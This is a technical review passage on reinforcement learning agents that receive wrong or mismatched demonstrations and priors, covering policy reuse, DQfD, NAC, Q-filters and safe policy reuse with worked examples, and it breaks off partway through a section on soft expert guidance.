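# Wrong demonstrations and priors in reinforcement learning, and how an agent can fall back on learning from scratch

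## Demonstrations, priors and the ways they can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. Learning from scratch can take a very long time, so engineers often supply recordings of a person doing the task, a rule for acting that another program learned on a similar task, or advice as the program learns. This guidance usually helps, but it can be wrong. The person may have been clumsy, the robot's arm may differ from the one in the recording, or the goal may have moved. A program that relies on wrong guidance can do worse than one that had none. For about twenty years, researchers have looked for designs that use good guidance and can still learn when the guidance is bad.

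### Learning from reward

Researchers call the learner the agent and everything it acts on the environment. At each step the agent observes a state (the angles of a robot's joints, say, or the stones on a board), takes an action and receives a number, the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, stresses that consequences can arrive late, which makes the problem harder than one-step prediction. The agent therefore tries to maximise the return, the sum of all rewards still to come, with distant ones usually counting for less:

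G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following π. *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) points out that an agent with good estimates of the best policy's Q-values can do nearly as well as possible by taking the highest-valued action in each state.

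Getting those estimates is the hard part. Q-learning, a classic method, corrects them a little after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, α is a small step size, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. These updates spread value backwards from the goal, first to the state next to it, then to the one before that. In large problems, a neural network called the critic replaces the table of Q-values.

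The maximum in the formula refers to the best next action, even if the agent takes a different one. The agent can therefore learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. *Learning to Play* (2026), another textbook, calls this off-policy learning, in contrast to on-policy methods, which learn about the policy that chooses the actions. Off-policy learning is important for guidance because it lets an agent learn from somebody else's behaviour.

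An agent also has to explore, because if it always takes the action that currently looks best, it may never find a better one. Most methods therefore add some randomness, which works tolerably when rewards are frequent but badly when they are sparse. *Reinforcement learning with Demonstrations from Mismatched Task under Sparse Reward* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot task with sparse rewards, in which the agent receives +1 when a peg is fully inside a hole and 0 at every other moment. Until the first success, every reward is 0, so no value spreads to other states. A few recordings of successful insertions help immediately because they contain both the rewarded state and a path to it.

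### Five ways in

Guidance here means anything the agent has beyond its own experience of the task. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions. A prior is a distribution over actions, or an estimate of values, fixed before learning on the task begins. An adviser, also called an expert, oracle or teacher, is a policy or value estimate that the agent may consult while it learns. Designers can introduce any of these at five places.

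Designers can add demonstrations to the replay buffer, the memory of past steps that off-policy agents usually keep and learn from by sampling. They can also add a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. This term can grow when the agent's actions differ from the demonstrator's, or it can be a KL penalty, which grows as the agent's action probabilities move away from those of a pretrained policy. Guidance can also take the form of proposed actions, where an adviser suggests a step or an old policy takes over for part of an episode, as in policy reuse.

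A less obvious way to use demonstrations is to change the action space. *APC-RL* (Rietz, Zuidberg dos Martires and Stork, 2026) uses models that turn an agent's abstract output into a movement resembling the demonstrations, so even random outputs produce sensible-looking motion.

The remaining place is the reward. A designer chooses a function Φ that scores states by how promising they look, and replaces the reward r with

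r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ of the starting state, provided the last term goes to zero. The agent's actions cannot change that amount, so the best policy stays the same however wrong Φ is. Guo and colleagues credit the proof to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). The guarantee covers only which policy is best, so a bad Φ can still mislead the agent throughout learning.

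### What can be wrong with it

The mildest fault is that the demonstrator was not very good at the task. Experimenters create such suboptimal demonstrations by mixing the behaviour of an agent saved early in training with that of the fully trained agent. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) does this, with at least half of the data suboptimal, and reports limited performance from a standard imitation method that treats every demonstration as optimal.

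Guidance can also be incomplete. Demonstrations usually cover a small part of the states an agent may reach, and a network trained on them can output more or less arbitrary values elsewhere. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) tests a related fault by deleting 20% of the observations from each demonstration. It also shows that flawed demonstrations can sometimes help. On one simulated task, disassembly, the agent succeeded more often with demonstrations that included random actions than with the clean originals, apparently because the pauses and detours covered more of the state space.

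Guidance can also be wrong because it was meant for a different task. Taylor and Stone (2009), in *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, use a pair of hallways to show how small the difference can be. The agent walks east to a junction, where it turns north or south into a dead end and stays there. Only the northern end gives a reward in the old task, and only the southern end does in the new one. The best policies for the two tasks differ only at the junction. An agent that copies the old policy reaches the junction correctly but then turns north, where there is no longer a reward.

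Demonstrations can be hard to imitate when the learner's body or dynamics differ from the expert's, even if the goal is the same. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that cannot copy the expert in every situation. A robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but not reach that point. A gripper may bring a peg close to a hole but fail to insert it because it lacks a human's sense of touch. If no policy available to the learner matches the expert's, the resulting error is irreducible, meaning that neither more computation nor a better algorithm will remove it.

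A policy learned on one task can fail on another because the sign of the control is reversed. *Cross-Domain Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Target Apprentice* (2018) tested this on a pendulum, keeping its dynamics the same but reversing the effect of the control. An agent that started from the old policy settled at a much lower average reward and never balanced the pendulum upright. A method that flipped the sign of the control transferred the same policy without loss.

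Finally, an attacker may supply bad guidance deliberately to make the agent fail, or an experimenter may do so to measure how much bad guidance the agent can tolerate. One simple test is to add recordings of failed attempts to the demonstrations.

Papers often call guidance "aligned" if it fits the task and "misaligned" if it does not. These terms are unrelated to AI alignment, and "matched" and "mismatched" are clearer.

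Guo and colleagues show how mismatched demonstrations lose their influence under sparse reward. They collected 40 demonstrations of 50 steps each on a hole shaped like the digit 0, then asked agents to fill holes shaped like 1, 2, 3 and 4. An agent that follows the recordings keeps failing on the new holes and receives no reward. After enough failures, its critic gives the demonstrated path a low value, and the agent avoids that path and searches the whole free space, even though the recordings still lead towards the hole. Learning from scratch also went poorly. Their method used the demonstrations to build Φ, with values pushed towards zero far from the recorded states, and it had the highest success rate on all four shapes. They concede that the benefit fades as the new task moves further from the old one.

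Using several priors does not necessarily solve the problem. A set of priors can lack a correct member in two senses. In the weak sense, no prior solves the whole task, but one is right in the first half and another in the second, so an agent could succeed by switching between them. In the strong sense, the agent must pass through a state where every prior gives the right action little or no probability. Averaging the priors does not help there, because if the weights wᵢ are nonnegative and add up to 1, Σ wᵢπᵢ(a|s) can never exceed the largest πᵢ(a|s), so the right action has to come from outside the set.

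### Ten steps to the right

Suppose a goal lies ten steps to the right. The agent can step left or right, an attempt lasts ten steps, and the only reward is at the goal. A prior puts 95% probability on left at each step. If the agent follows this prior, its chance of taking the ten right steps it needs is 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³, compared with 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, if it chooses at random.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of a right step | Chance of reaching the goal |
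|---|---|---|
| Prior that favours right | 0.95 | about 60% |
| At random | 0.5 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Prior that favours left | 0.05 | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| Coin toss at every step between random and the left prior | 0.275 | about 1 in 400,000 |
| Coin toss once per attempt between random and the left prior | 0.5 or 0.05 | about 1 in 2,000 |

At a thousand attempts a second, the random agent reaches the goal in about a second on average, while the agent with the left-leaning prior needs over 300 years. Longer attempts barely help, because even on an endless line, a walker that steps right 5% of the time has a chance of only (0.05/0.95)¹⁰, about 10⁻¹³, of ever reaching the goal. Learning doesn't correct the prior either, since every attempt returns zero and leaves the Q-values unchanged. Wrong guidance can therefore be much worse than none, and its errors are hard to notice when reward is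 sparse, which is also when guidance is attractive.

The agents in the last two rows both ignore the prior half of the time, but how often they make that choice matters for design. The agent that decides once per attempt does worse than random search by only a factor of two, while the one that decides at every step does worse by a factor of about 400.

### Two safety nets

"Safety net" can refer either to demonstrations or to learning without them. Demonstrations can help an agent that would never find the reward by exploring. If the guidance is bad, the agent can still learn from scratch, provided the design has a fallback that lets it learn as if it had no guidance.

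A fallback protects eventual performance, but it does not make the agent safe during training and may well make it less safe, because learning from scratch means trying actions that nobody has vetted. A robot arm that abandons a bad demonstration goes back to making more or less random movements next to whatever is on the table. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite safety as one reason to minimize interaction with the environment, though they argue that a learner unable to copy its expert everywhere needs some interaction.

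Falling back on learning from scratch can also fail. If the goal is a hundred steps away and each attempt lasts a hundred steps, random search succeeds about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so an agent that stops relying on its bad prior is still stuck.

### Measuring the damage

The natural baseline for judging guidance is the same learning algorithm trained from scratch on the same task. If guidance makes the agent learn more slowly than this baseline or reach a lower final performance, researchers call the effect negative transfer. Useful measures of robustness are early learning speed, final performance and the total reward lost during training.

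Taylor and Stone go through the common measures and find drawbacks in each. The jumpstart, meaning performance before any learning on the new task, leaves out the learning itself. Time to reach a threshold depends on who picked the threshold. Final performance requires knowing when learning has finished, which can be hard to tell. Total reward, the area under the learning curve, depends on when the experiment stops: given long enough, a slow learner that ends slightly higher overtakes a quick one that levels off. They also describe a transfer ratio,

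(area with transfer − area without) / area without

With areas of 1,000 and 500, the ratio is 1. If a fixed bonus added to every episode raises both areas by 500, the ratio drops to 0.5, although neither agent has changed its behaviour. They recommend using several measures together, which seems right, particularly for bad guidance, because an agent can perform much worse than the baseline early on and still match it by the end.

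Formal definitions of negative transfer can also depend on the time horizon. *Theoretically-Grounded Policy Advice from Multiple Teachers in Reinforcement Learning Settings* (2016) uses regret, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best policy, and defines transfer as negative when the ratio between two policies' regrets up to step T exceeds 1. The same advice may therefore be harmful at one T and helpful at another.

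Obtaining guidance also takes time. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) distinguishes weak transfer, which ignores time spent on earlier tasks, from strong transfer, which counts it. Most of the methods in Taylor and Stone's survey leave this time out, which makes guidance look better than it is.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The best-known agent to do better without guidance plays the board game Go, although the guidance in that case was not wrong in the usual sense. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which did use such guidance, first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through reinforcement learning. One version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

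*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules, started with random play and learned from games against itself. After 36 hours of training it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it won a match against that version 100–0. The team also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. This network started out stronger and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player overtook it in playing strength within the first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues warn that human data may "impose a ceiling" on performance.

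The move-predicting network only imitated human games, so its defeat is weak evidence about agents that start from human games and then learn further. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it began from human data but used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 after training for 40 days on 29 million games against itself. Master also had handcrafted features that Zero lacked, so the match does not isolate the effect of the human games.

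Go is also unusually well suited to learning from scratch. One side wins every game of self-play, so even two random players produce a useful signal each time they finish. A robot arm that never gets its peg into the hole gets no such signal, because it receives zero reward after every attempt.

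## Reusing a library of old policies when none fits the new task

A robot that has learned to reach several rooms in a building has one policy per room. When its owner sends it somewhere new, an old policy may take it most of the way there or in the opposite direction, and the robot has to find out which by trying. Fernández and Veloso (2006), in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, proposed a method for this situation called policy reuse. One of their experiments uses a library of old policies, none of which suits the new task.

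In their setting, the old and new tasks share the same map and moves and differ only in where the reward is. A mismatched policy therefore still steers the agent around walls and through doors, but towards the wrong room. Once the agent is in the room with the new goal, policies for goals elsewhere will mostly lead it out again, so the last few correct actions usually have to come from outside the library.

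### Following one old policy for part of each episode

The basic building block is π-reuse, which handles a single old policy. At each step the agent follows the old policy with probability ψ and the new policy it is learning with probability 1 − ψ. Fernández and Veloso start ψ at 1 and multiply it by 0.95 after every step, so the agent mostly follows the old policy early in an episode and rarely does by the end.

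When the agent acts for itself, it uses an ε-greedy rule, which means that it sometimes takes the action with the highest Q-value and sometimes a random one. They set the chance of the highest-valued action to 1 − ψ as well. This gives three probabilities that change over the episode:

| Step of the episode | Old policy, ψ | Agent's own best action, (1 − ψ)² | Random action, ψ(1 − ψ) |
|---|---|---|---|
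| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 14 | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| 50 | 8% | 84% | 7% |
| 100 | under 1% | 99% | under 1% |

In an episode of 100 steps, the agent takes about 20 actions from the old policy, about 10 at random, and the other 70 based on its own Q-values. It updates its Q-values after every step, and it can learn even from the steps where it followed the old policy because Q-learning is off-policy.

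The decay of ψ protects the agent somewhat within an episode, but ψ returns to 1 at the start of each new one, so the old policy still controls the opening steps however often it has failed. In the earlier example, where the goal is ten steps to the right and each attempt allows ten steps, an agent using π-reuse with a policy that always steps left would never succeed. Its first step would always be to the left, and the remaining nine could not make up the distance.

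### One good policy, one bad policy

Fernández and Veloso tested π-reuse in a simulated office of 24 by 21 cells, divided by walls into rooms. The agent starts each episode at a random position and can move one cell north, east, south or west, with a random error of up to 0.2 of a cell. It receives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. An episode ends at the goal or after 100 steps. Each agent trained for 2,000 episodes, and the curves average ten runs.

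The curves plot the gain, which is the average discounted reward per episode since training began. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that always reached the goal in 31 steps would have a gain of about 0.2, and one that always took 58 steps would have about 0.05.

Reusing an old policy for a goal in the same room as the new one raised the gain above 0.15 within 100 episodes, and the gain stayed around 0.2 after 400. With a less similar policy, the gain rose above 0.1 after 200 episodes and reached about 0.15 after 500. With either of two very different policies, however, it stayed below 0.05, which was worse than learning from scratch. π-reuse has no way to escape this negative transfer.

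The gain doesn't show how good the learned policy is, though, because it includes the steps that the old policy wasted. Fernández and Veloso (2005), in *Exploration and Policy Reuse*, measured the gain and the learned policy separately. After every 100 episodes, they saved the agent's Q-values and tested them for 1,000 episodes without the old policy. By the end of training, agents that had reused a very different policy performed about as well as agents that had learned from scratch. The runs varied a great deal because an agent began to improve only after it first found a path to the goal, which could happen early or late.

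So the bad policy greatly reduced the agent's reward during training but had little lasting effect on what it learned. Discounting accounts for part of the reduction. A 20-step detour multiplies the reward for reaching the goal by 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, even if the agent's own Q-values are already excellent.

### Making the new policy a candidate

With several old policies, the agent also has to choose among them. Fernández and Veloso call their algorithm for this PRQ-Learning. It keeps an average gain W for each old policy and for the new one that the agent is learning, all starting at 0. Every episode then has four steps:

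1. The agent picks one policy j from the whole set with probability P(j) = exp(τWⱼ) / Σ exp(τWᵢ), a rule known as softmax.
2. If it picks an old policy, it uses π-reuse for the episode. If it picks the new policy, it takes the action with the highest Q-value at every step and ignores the library.
3. It updates its Q-values throughout the episode and adds the reward to the average for the policy it picked.
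4. It raises τ by 0.05.

The parameter τ starts at 0, so the agent initially picks every policy equally often. As τ grows, the agent increasingly favours the policy with the highest average.

The agent can fall back on learning from scratch because the set of policies it chooses from includes the new one. When it picks the new policy, it ignores the old ones for the entire episode, like the agent in the ten-step example that tossed a coin once per attempt. Because it chooses only once per episode, PRQ-Learning can't switch from one old policy to another partway through, whereas later methods that choose at each state can.

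Fernández and Veloso tested the algorithm with three libraries. Two each contained one similar policy and three very different ones, and with these the gain passed 0.1 within 500 episodes and ended above 0.25. The third contained only the three very different policies, and with it the learning curve resembled that of an agent learning from scratch with a greedy strategy, which always takes the highest-valued action. Fernández and Veloso concluded that the algorithm had identified the old policies as useless and switched to the best strategy available.

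### How good was the fallback?

PRQ-Learning matched the greedy agent that learned from scratch, but this "best strategy available" was not very good. The greedy agent slowly reached a gain of almost 0.1. An ε-greedy agent, which also learned from scratch and moved evenly from fully random to fully greedy over the 2,000 episodes, finished with the highest gain of the four strategies tested.

The separate tests in the 2005 report by Fernández and Veloso support the same conclusion. The greedy agent's results varied widely between runs. Because it explored too little, it learned a worse policy than the ε-greedy agent, and even a worse one than an agent that moved at random throughout training. The random agent earned almost nothing as it learned, but it visited more of the building, and off-policy learning turned those visits into useful Q-values.

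Whether PRQ-Learning passed its test therefore depends on which agent it is compared with. Without its library it is a greedy Q-learner, so the greedy agent is the proper from-scratch baseline, and against that baseline there was no visible negative transfer. But someone who had only those three policies would have done better to delete them and train an ε-greedy agent. The match with the greedy baseline is also judged from two similar-looking curves, and greedy runs vary so much that ten of them could hide a moderate loss. *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026) measures an old policy's effect more directly, as the area under the learning curve minus the area for a matched run with no old policy.

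Some evidence favours the algorithm. In *Learning domain structure through probabilistic policy reuse in reinforcement learning*, Fernández and Veloso (2012) trained agents on 50 goals spread across the same building. The greedy, ε-greedy and Boltzmann agents (Boltzmann applies softmax to individual actions) all levelled off at a gain of about 0.12, without very significant differences, so the greedy strategy's weakness in the 2006 experiment may have been particular to the one goal tested there. Policy reuse with a growing library reached more than 0.2. Even a library that held only the first policy learned gave about 0.16, although that policy must have been a poor match for many of the goals.

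This later paper also states that the algorithm does no worse than learning from scratch when no policy fits, but the support for this is the same experiment with three mismatched policies. The paper's theorem doesn't cover this case, because its guarantee of a minimum gain requires the library to contain a sufficiently similar policy for every possible task.

### Why the switch takes time

Even a good fallback helps only when the agent uses it. Suppose that the new policy has a gain of 0.10 and each of three old policies has 0.02, and hold these numbers fixed. The probability of picking the new policy is then

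P(new) = exp(0.10τ) / [exp(0.10τ) + 3 exp(0.02τ)] = 1 / [1 + 3 exp(−0.08τ)]

The table compares this with an agent whose new policy still has a gain of 0 because the agent has not found the goal on its own.

| Episode | τ | P(new) if its gain is 0.10 | P(new) if its gain is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 100 | 5 | 33% | 23% |
| 500 | 25 | 71% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 95% | 11% |
| 2,000 | 100 | 99.9% | 4% |

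In the first case, the agent spends about 350 of its 2,000 episodes on useless old policies, even though the new policy is five times as good from the start. The number of wasted episodes is roughly ln(1 + n) / (0.05 × gap), where n is the number of old policies and the gap is the difference in gain. Halving the gap doubles this number, and going from three old policies to thirty multiplies it by about 2.5.

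The second case is more worrying, because the agent uses its fallback less and less. Old policies can collect a little reward by accident, since π-reuse mixes in random steps and some episodes start near the goal. If this happens before the new policy has had any success, softmax favours the old policies, and the rising τ strengthens that preference. The agent may still recover, because it keeps learning Q-values in episodes that begin with an old policy. But the new policy's gain can rise only when the agent picks it, and that gain is an average that includes all its early failures. After 100 episodes with no reward, the new policy would need another 50 with a reward of 0.3 each to bring its average up to 0.1.

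In practice, gains change during training. In a run where the library contained a similar policy, Fernández and Veloso found that the new policy's gain began to rise around episode 100, but the policy became the most likely choice only after about episode 400.

### Two changes to the selection rule

PRQ-Learning can also stop exploring too early. Once the new policy gets more reward than the old ones, the agent picks it nearly every time and follows it greedily, so it may keep taking a mediocre route to the goal. *An Optimal Online Method of Selecting Source Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses this problem by changing both how the agent chooses a policy and how it explores with the new one. The agent chooses among old policies with UCB1, a rule that adds a bonus to the average gain of any policy the agent has rarely tried. When it doesn't reuse an old policy, it follows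 an ε-greedy strategy with 10% random actions, so it never stops exploring.

At episode k, the agent now reuses an old policy with probability 1,500 / (k + 1,500), regardless of the gains. Early failures therefore can't stop it from trying the new policy, and the paper proves that the Q-values eventually converge to the correct ones. The paper also reports about the same performance as ordinary Q-learning when no old policy is useful. But under this schedule, an agent with a worthless library still reuses old policies in about 1,950 of its 4,000 training episodes. The learning curves don't include the rewards from those episodes, because they plot separate greedy tests run after each training episode.

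*Clustering Markov Decision Processes For Continual Transfer* (Mahmud, Hawasly and colleagues, 2013) treats the from-scratch learner and the old policies as options in one selection problem. A bandit algorithm learns from experience which option earns the most reward, and its regret bound is meant to keep the agent from doing much worse than reinforcement learning alone. The method also keeps the library small, because an agent with too many old policies uses up its episodes testing them. Other methods use Bayesian weights instead of averages and bonuses.

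All of this requires further trials on the new task. *Lever* (2026) studies agents that must solve new tasks from a fixed library without further interaction, so they cannot learn from scratch.

### When the old policy is there for safety

In the methods above, the agent falls back on its own learning, but in *Probabilistic Policy Reuse for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2019) it falls back on a baseline policy. The agent chooses its own actions in familiar states and hands control to the baseline policy in unfamiliar ones, where a random action might, for example, crash a helicopter.

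The agent stores cases, each consisting of a state, an action and an estimated value. In a new state it measures the distance d to the nearest stored state and follows the baseline with a probability that rises with d. The basic form of this risk function is

risk(s) = 1 − 1 / (1 + exp[(k/θ)(d − θ)])

Here θ is the distance at which a state stops counting as familiar, and k controls how abruptly the risk rises. The risk replaces ψ in π-reuse. García and Fernández also shift the curve towards smaller distances, so the baseline acts about 73% of the time at the boundary instead of half. In one comparison with k = 12, the shift reduced the number of unfamiliar states treated as familiar from about 122 to 47 per 6,000-step episode.

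The agent starts with no cases, so at first the baseline chooses every action. Later, in familiar states, the agent takes the stored action plus a little random noise. It adds or revises cases only after episodes whose total reward is close to the best so far, and it replaces a stored action if the new one led to a better result than expected.

They tested this on a simulated helicopter that has to hover in wind. With a crash-free but mediocre baseline and k = 6, the agent never crashed in training and performed about as well as their earlier algorithm, which switched to the baseline abruptly at θ and did crash. With k = 12, which made the curve steeper, the agent had some crashes. The results were similar in a business simulator, with bankruptcies in place of crashes.

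These results rely on the baseline being safe. García and Fernández assume that it can demonstrate the task without accidents and that the actions it suggests in unfamiliar states are at least safer than random exploration. If that is false, the agent gives control to a bad baseline where it has no experience of its own, then stores the baseline's actions as its first cases.

The helicopter experiments included two worse baselines, one that crashed occasionally and one that crashed constantly. With the first, the agent still learned a near-optimal policy, perhaps because the baseline acted partly at random and the agent kept only its better episodes. With the second, final performance fell sharply. The agent could no longer avoid crashes with either baseline, but it crashed less often than the baseline did, and mostly early in training.

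The experiment didn't include an agent with no baseline, so we can't tell whether the worst baseline was worse than having none. An agent learning from scratch would have crashed a great deal too. The agent has no way to abandon the baseline altogether, because the noise is small and the agent searches only near actions that first came from the baseline. García and Fernández acknowledge that such a search can get stuck at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. More noise would let the agent move further from a bad baseline but would also cause more crashes, and they suggest increasing the noise gradually from one training run to the next.

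## Demonstrations in the learner's loss and memory

In policy reuse, an old policy chooses some of the agent's actions, and its influence fades once the agent stops using it. Demonstrations added to the agent's loss or replay buffer can have a more lasting effect, because the agent keeps learning from them even when it chooses every action itself.

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) uses demonstrations in both the learner's loss and its memory. Its method, DQfD, learns Atari games from recordings of people playing. It first trains a Q-value network on the recordings alone, then lets the agent play and add its own experience to the replay buffer. When the buffer is full, new experience overwrites the agent's older experience but never the demonstrations.

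### A loss without the reward

Ordinary Q-learning works badly on recordings alone. Demonstrations contain only a few of the possible actions, so the network has no data on the others and may give them high values for no reason. The maximum in the Q-learning update then spreads those values to other states. To prevent this, Hester and colleagues added a margin loss:

J = max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a*)

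Here a* is the demonstrated action, and the margin m(a) is zero for a* and positive for every other action. The loss is zero only when the demonstrated action's value exceeds every other action's value by at least the margin. The reward doesn't appear in the formula, so the loss raises the demonstrated action's value whether that action won or lost the game.

DQfD also has Q-learning losses, which, unlike the margin loss, use the reward, so the trained values are a compromise between the two. Suppose the demonstrated action in some state is worth 0.2, another action is worth 1.0, and the margin is 0.1. If the network has both values right, the margin loss is 1.0 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.9, and training reduces it by raising the worse action's value and lowering the better one's. If a squared loss pulls each value back towards the truth and the margin loss has weight λ, the values settle at 0.2 + λ/2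 and 1.0 − λ/2 for λ up to 0.9, at which point the margin is satisfied.

| Weight λ | Value of the demonstrated action | Value of the other action | Action the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | The better one |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.75 | The better one |
| 0.9 or more | 0.65 | 0.55 | The demonstrated one |

The ranking of the two actions flips when λ passes 0.8, the true difference between their values. So for a given weight, learning from reward can correct a demonstration that is badly wrong but not one that is slightly wrong. In practice, wrong demonstrations probably do more harm than this, because an agent that prefers the demonstrated action rarely tries the other one and so collects little data that could raise its estimated value.

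With human demonstrations of the game it was learning, DQfD scored higher than a similar agent without demonstrations on 41 of 42 games over the first million steps, and the other agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD also beat the best demonstration on 14 games, so the margin loss does not always limit an agent to its demonstrator's level.

### Learning from the demonstrations' rewards

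*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2018) removes the imitation loss. Its method, Normalized Actor-Critic (NAC), applies the same reinforcement learning update to the demonstrations and to the agent's own experience, so the demonstrations must include rewards.

NAC computes both the value of a state and the agent's policy from the Q-values:

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

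π(a|s) = exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/α)

The parameter α controls how random the policy is. A standard update moves Q(s, a) towards the target r + γV(s′). NAC's main update uses the same error but applies it to the difference Q(s, a) − V(s). Since V(s) depends on the values of all the actions, increasing this difference raises the value of the sampled action and lowers the values of the others, each in proportion to its probability. A second update keeps V(s) close to its own target.

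Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose any of three actions, and the demonstrated one is 0.3 better than estimated. A full step of the main update raises that action's value by 0.2 and lowers the other two by 0.1 each. If the demonstrated action is 0.3 worse than estimated, the signs reverse. Like the margin, this normalisation prevents actions missing from the recordings from keeping high values for no reason, but the reward determines whether the demonstrated action's value rises or falls.

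In the state with values of 0.2 and 1.0, NAC stops raising the demonstrated action's estimated value once it reaches 0.2. If the estimate for the other action is still 0 and α is 0.1, the setting Gao and colleagues used in their driving experiments, the agent tries the other action about 12% of the time. After learning that this action is worth 1.0, the agent chooses it more than 99.9% of the time.

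The derivation assumes that the agent chose the recorded actions itself, which is false for demonstrations. Gao and colleagues tried the standard correction, which reweights each recorded action by how likely the agent would be to take it. The correction made performance worse, so they left it out.

They first compared NAC with DQfD on a small grid where two paths lead to the goal and falling into water ends the episode. The demonstrations showed only the longer path. Both agents learned that path from the demonstrations, but after practising in the grid, only NAC found the shorter one. DQfD may have kept to the longer path because, as in the calculation above, even a small imitation loss could outweigh the difference in value between the paths. If the paths took 8 and 12 steps, a discount factor of 0.99 would make them worth about 0.92 and 0.89 at the start, a difference of less than 0.04.

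### Driving with the worst action

The main test of bad demonstrations used Torcs, a racing game in which the agent receives an image of the track and picks one of nine combinations of steering and speed. Gao and colleagues had a trained agent choose the action with the lowest Q-value in 30%, 50% or 80% of the data. They did this while the agent was driving, so a bad action also affected the states that followed.

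With 30% bad actions in the demonstrations, NAC did better than DQfD and behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrated actions. Performance fell most for behaviour cloning and somewhat less for DQfD. Gao and colleagues describe the results at 50% and 80% as similar. They published learning curves rather than a table of scores, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps.

Gao and colleagues also collected about 150,000 steps from three non-expert players, who each drove for three hours. With these recordings, DQfD was ahead at first, but NAC soon overtook it. They suggest that DQfD's imitation loss became harmful because the human driving was suboptimal.

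These demonstrations were noisy but not wrong for the task. The recorded rewards were correct, and Torcs gave one at every step, with more for speed along the lane and −10 for damage to the car, so an agent that learns from rewards can learn from a recording of a crash. NAC also worked with a cruder reward, the square of the car's speed in any direction, but that reward also came at every step. If the reward were sparse, a failed demonstration would contain only zero rewards. If the recordings came from a task with a different goal and kept their old rewards, NAC would learn to pursue the old goal, even though it has no imitation loss.

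The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the imitation loss either. In NAC's published algorithm, the agent stops sampling the demonstrations when it starts to act, whereas DQfD samples them throughout training. Some of NAC's advantage after practice may come from no longer sampling the demonstrations.

In the test with good recordings, Gao and colleagues trained some agents without demonstrations. Those agents performed poorly at first, though nearly all the methods eventually learned to drive. For the corrupted recordings, Gao and colleagues discuss only agents that used them, so it is unclear whether demonstrations with 80% bad actions are better than none.

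### Imitating only when the critic agrees

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, had already proposed a way to keep the imitation loss but switch it off for bad actions. Their agent has a critic and a separate policy network, the actor, which controls a simulated robot arm. The imitation loss is the squared distance between the actor's action and the demonstrated one. The Q-filter applies this loss only where

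Q(s, demonstrated action) > Q(s, actor's own action)

In the worked example, the demonstrated action is worth 0.2, so an actor that chooses the action worth 1.0 ignores the demonstration, while an actor whose own action is worth 0.1 imitates it. If the critic is accurate, the filter therefore keeps the demonstration only while it helps.

An untrained critic makes the filter unreliable, since its values have nothing to do with the rewards and either action may come out ahead. Suppose that the actor has the better action and that the critic's two estimates have independent, normally distributed errors. The chance that the filter wrongly tells the actor to imitate the action worth 0.2 is then as follows:

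| Typical error of the critic | Chance of imitating the worse action |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Practically 0 |
| 0.3 | 3% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 3 | 43% |
| Estimates unrelated to the true values | 50% |

In practice, the critic's errors are not independent, because training pushes the actor towards the actions the critic values most, including those it overestimates. The filter may then reject a good demonstration. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) reports worse results with a Q-filter than with an imitation loss that fades smoothly. It suggests two possible reasons: the critic's early mistakes and the lack of a smooth transition. A fading loss avoids the first problem, but it fades at the same rate whether the demonstrations are good or bad. The Q-filter was also a baseline in a robot-arm experiment in *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop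 Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Van and colleagues, 2026), where its final policies never succeeded after learning from human demonstrations that stopped short of the goal.

Nair and colleagues' own results were much better. They recorded 100 demonstrations per task in virtual reality. In one task, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, only 7 of the 100 succeeded, but the agent still learned about twice as fast as one without demonstrations.

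The agent could still learn from the other 93 because it used hindsight experience replay, which stores each attempt a second time as if the target had been where the puck stopped. A missed shot then serves as a correct demonstration of how to reach that spot. The agent without demonstrations used the same technique on its own attempts, so the comparison is fair, but it tests the whole method rather than the filter alone.

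### A limit that loosens over time

*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance* (Jing, Ma and colleagues, 2019) traces the problem to how methods combine imitation with reward. Many add a penalty for behaving differently from the demonstrator, such as a KL penalty. A penalty with a fixed weight never goes away, so the agent ends up compromising between imitation and reward even after it has become better than the demonstrator.

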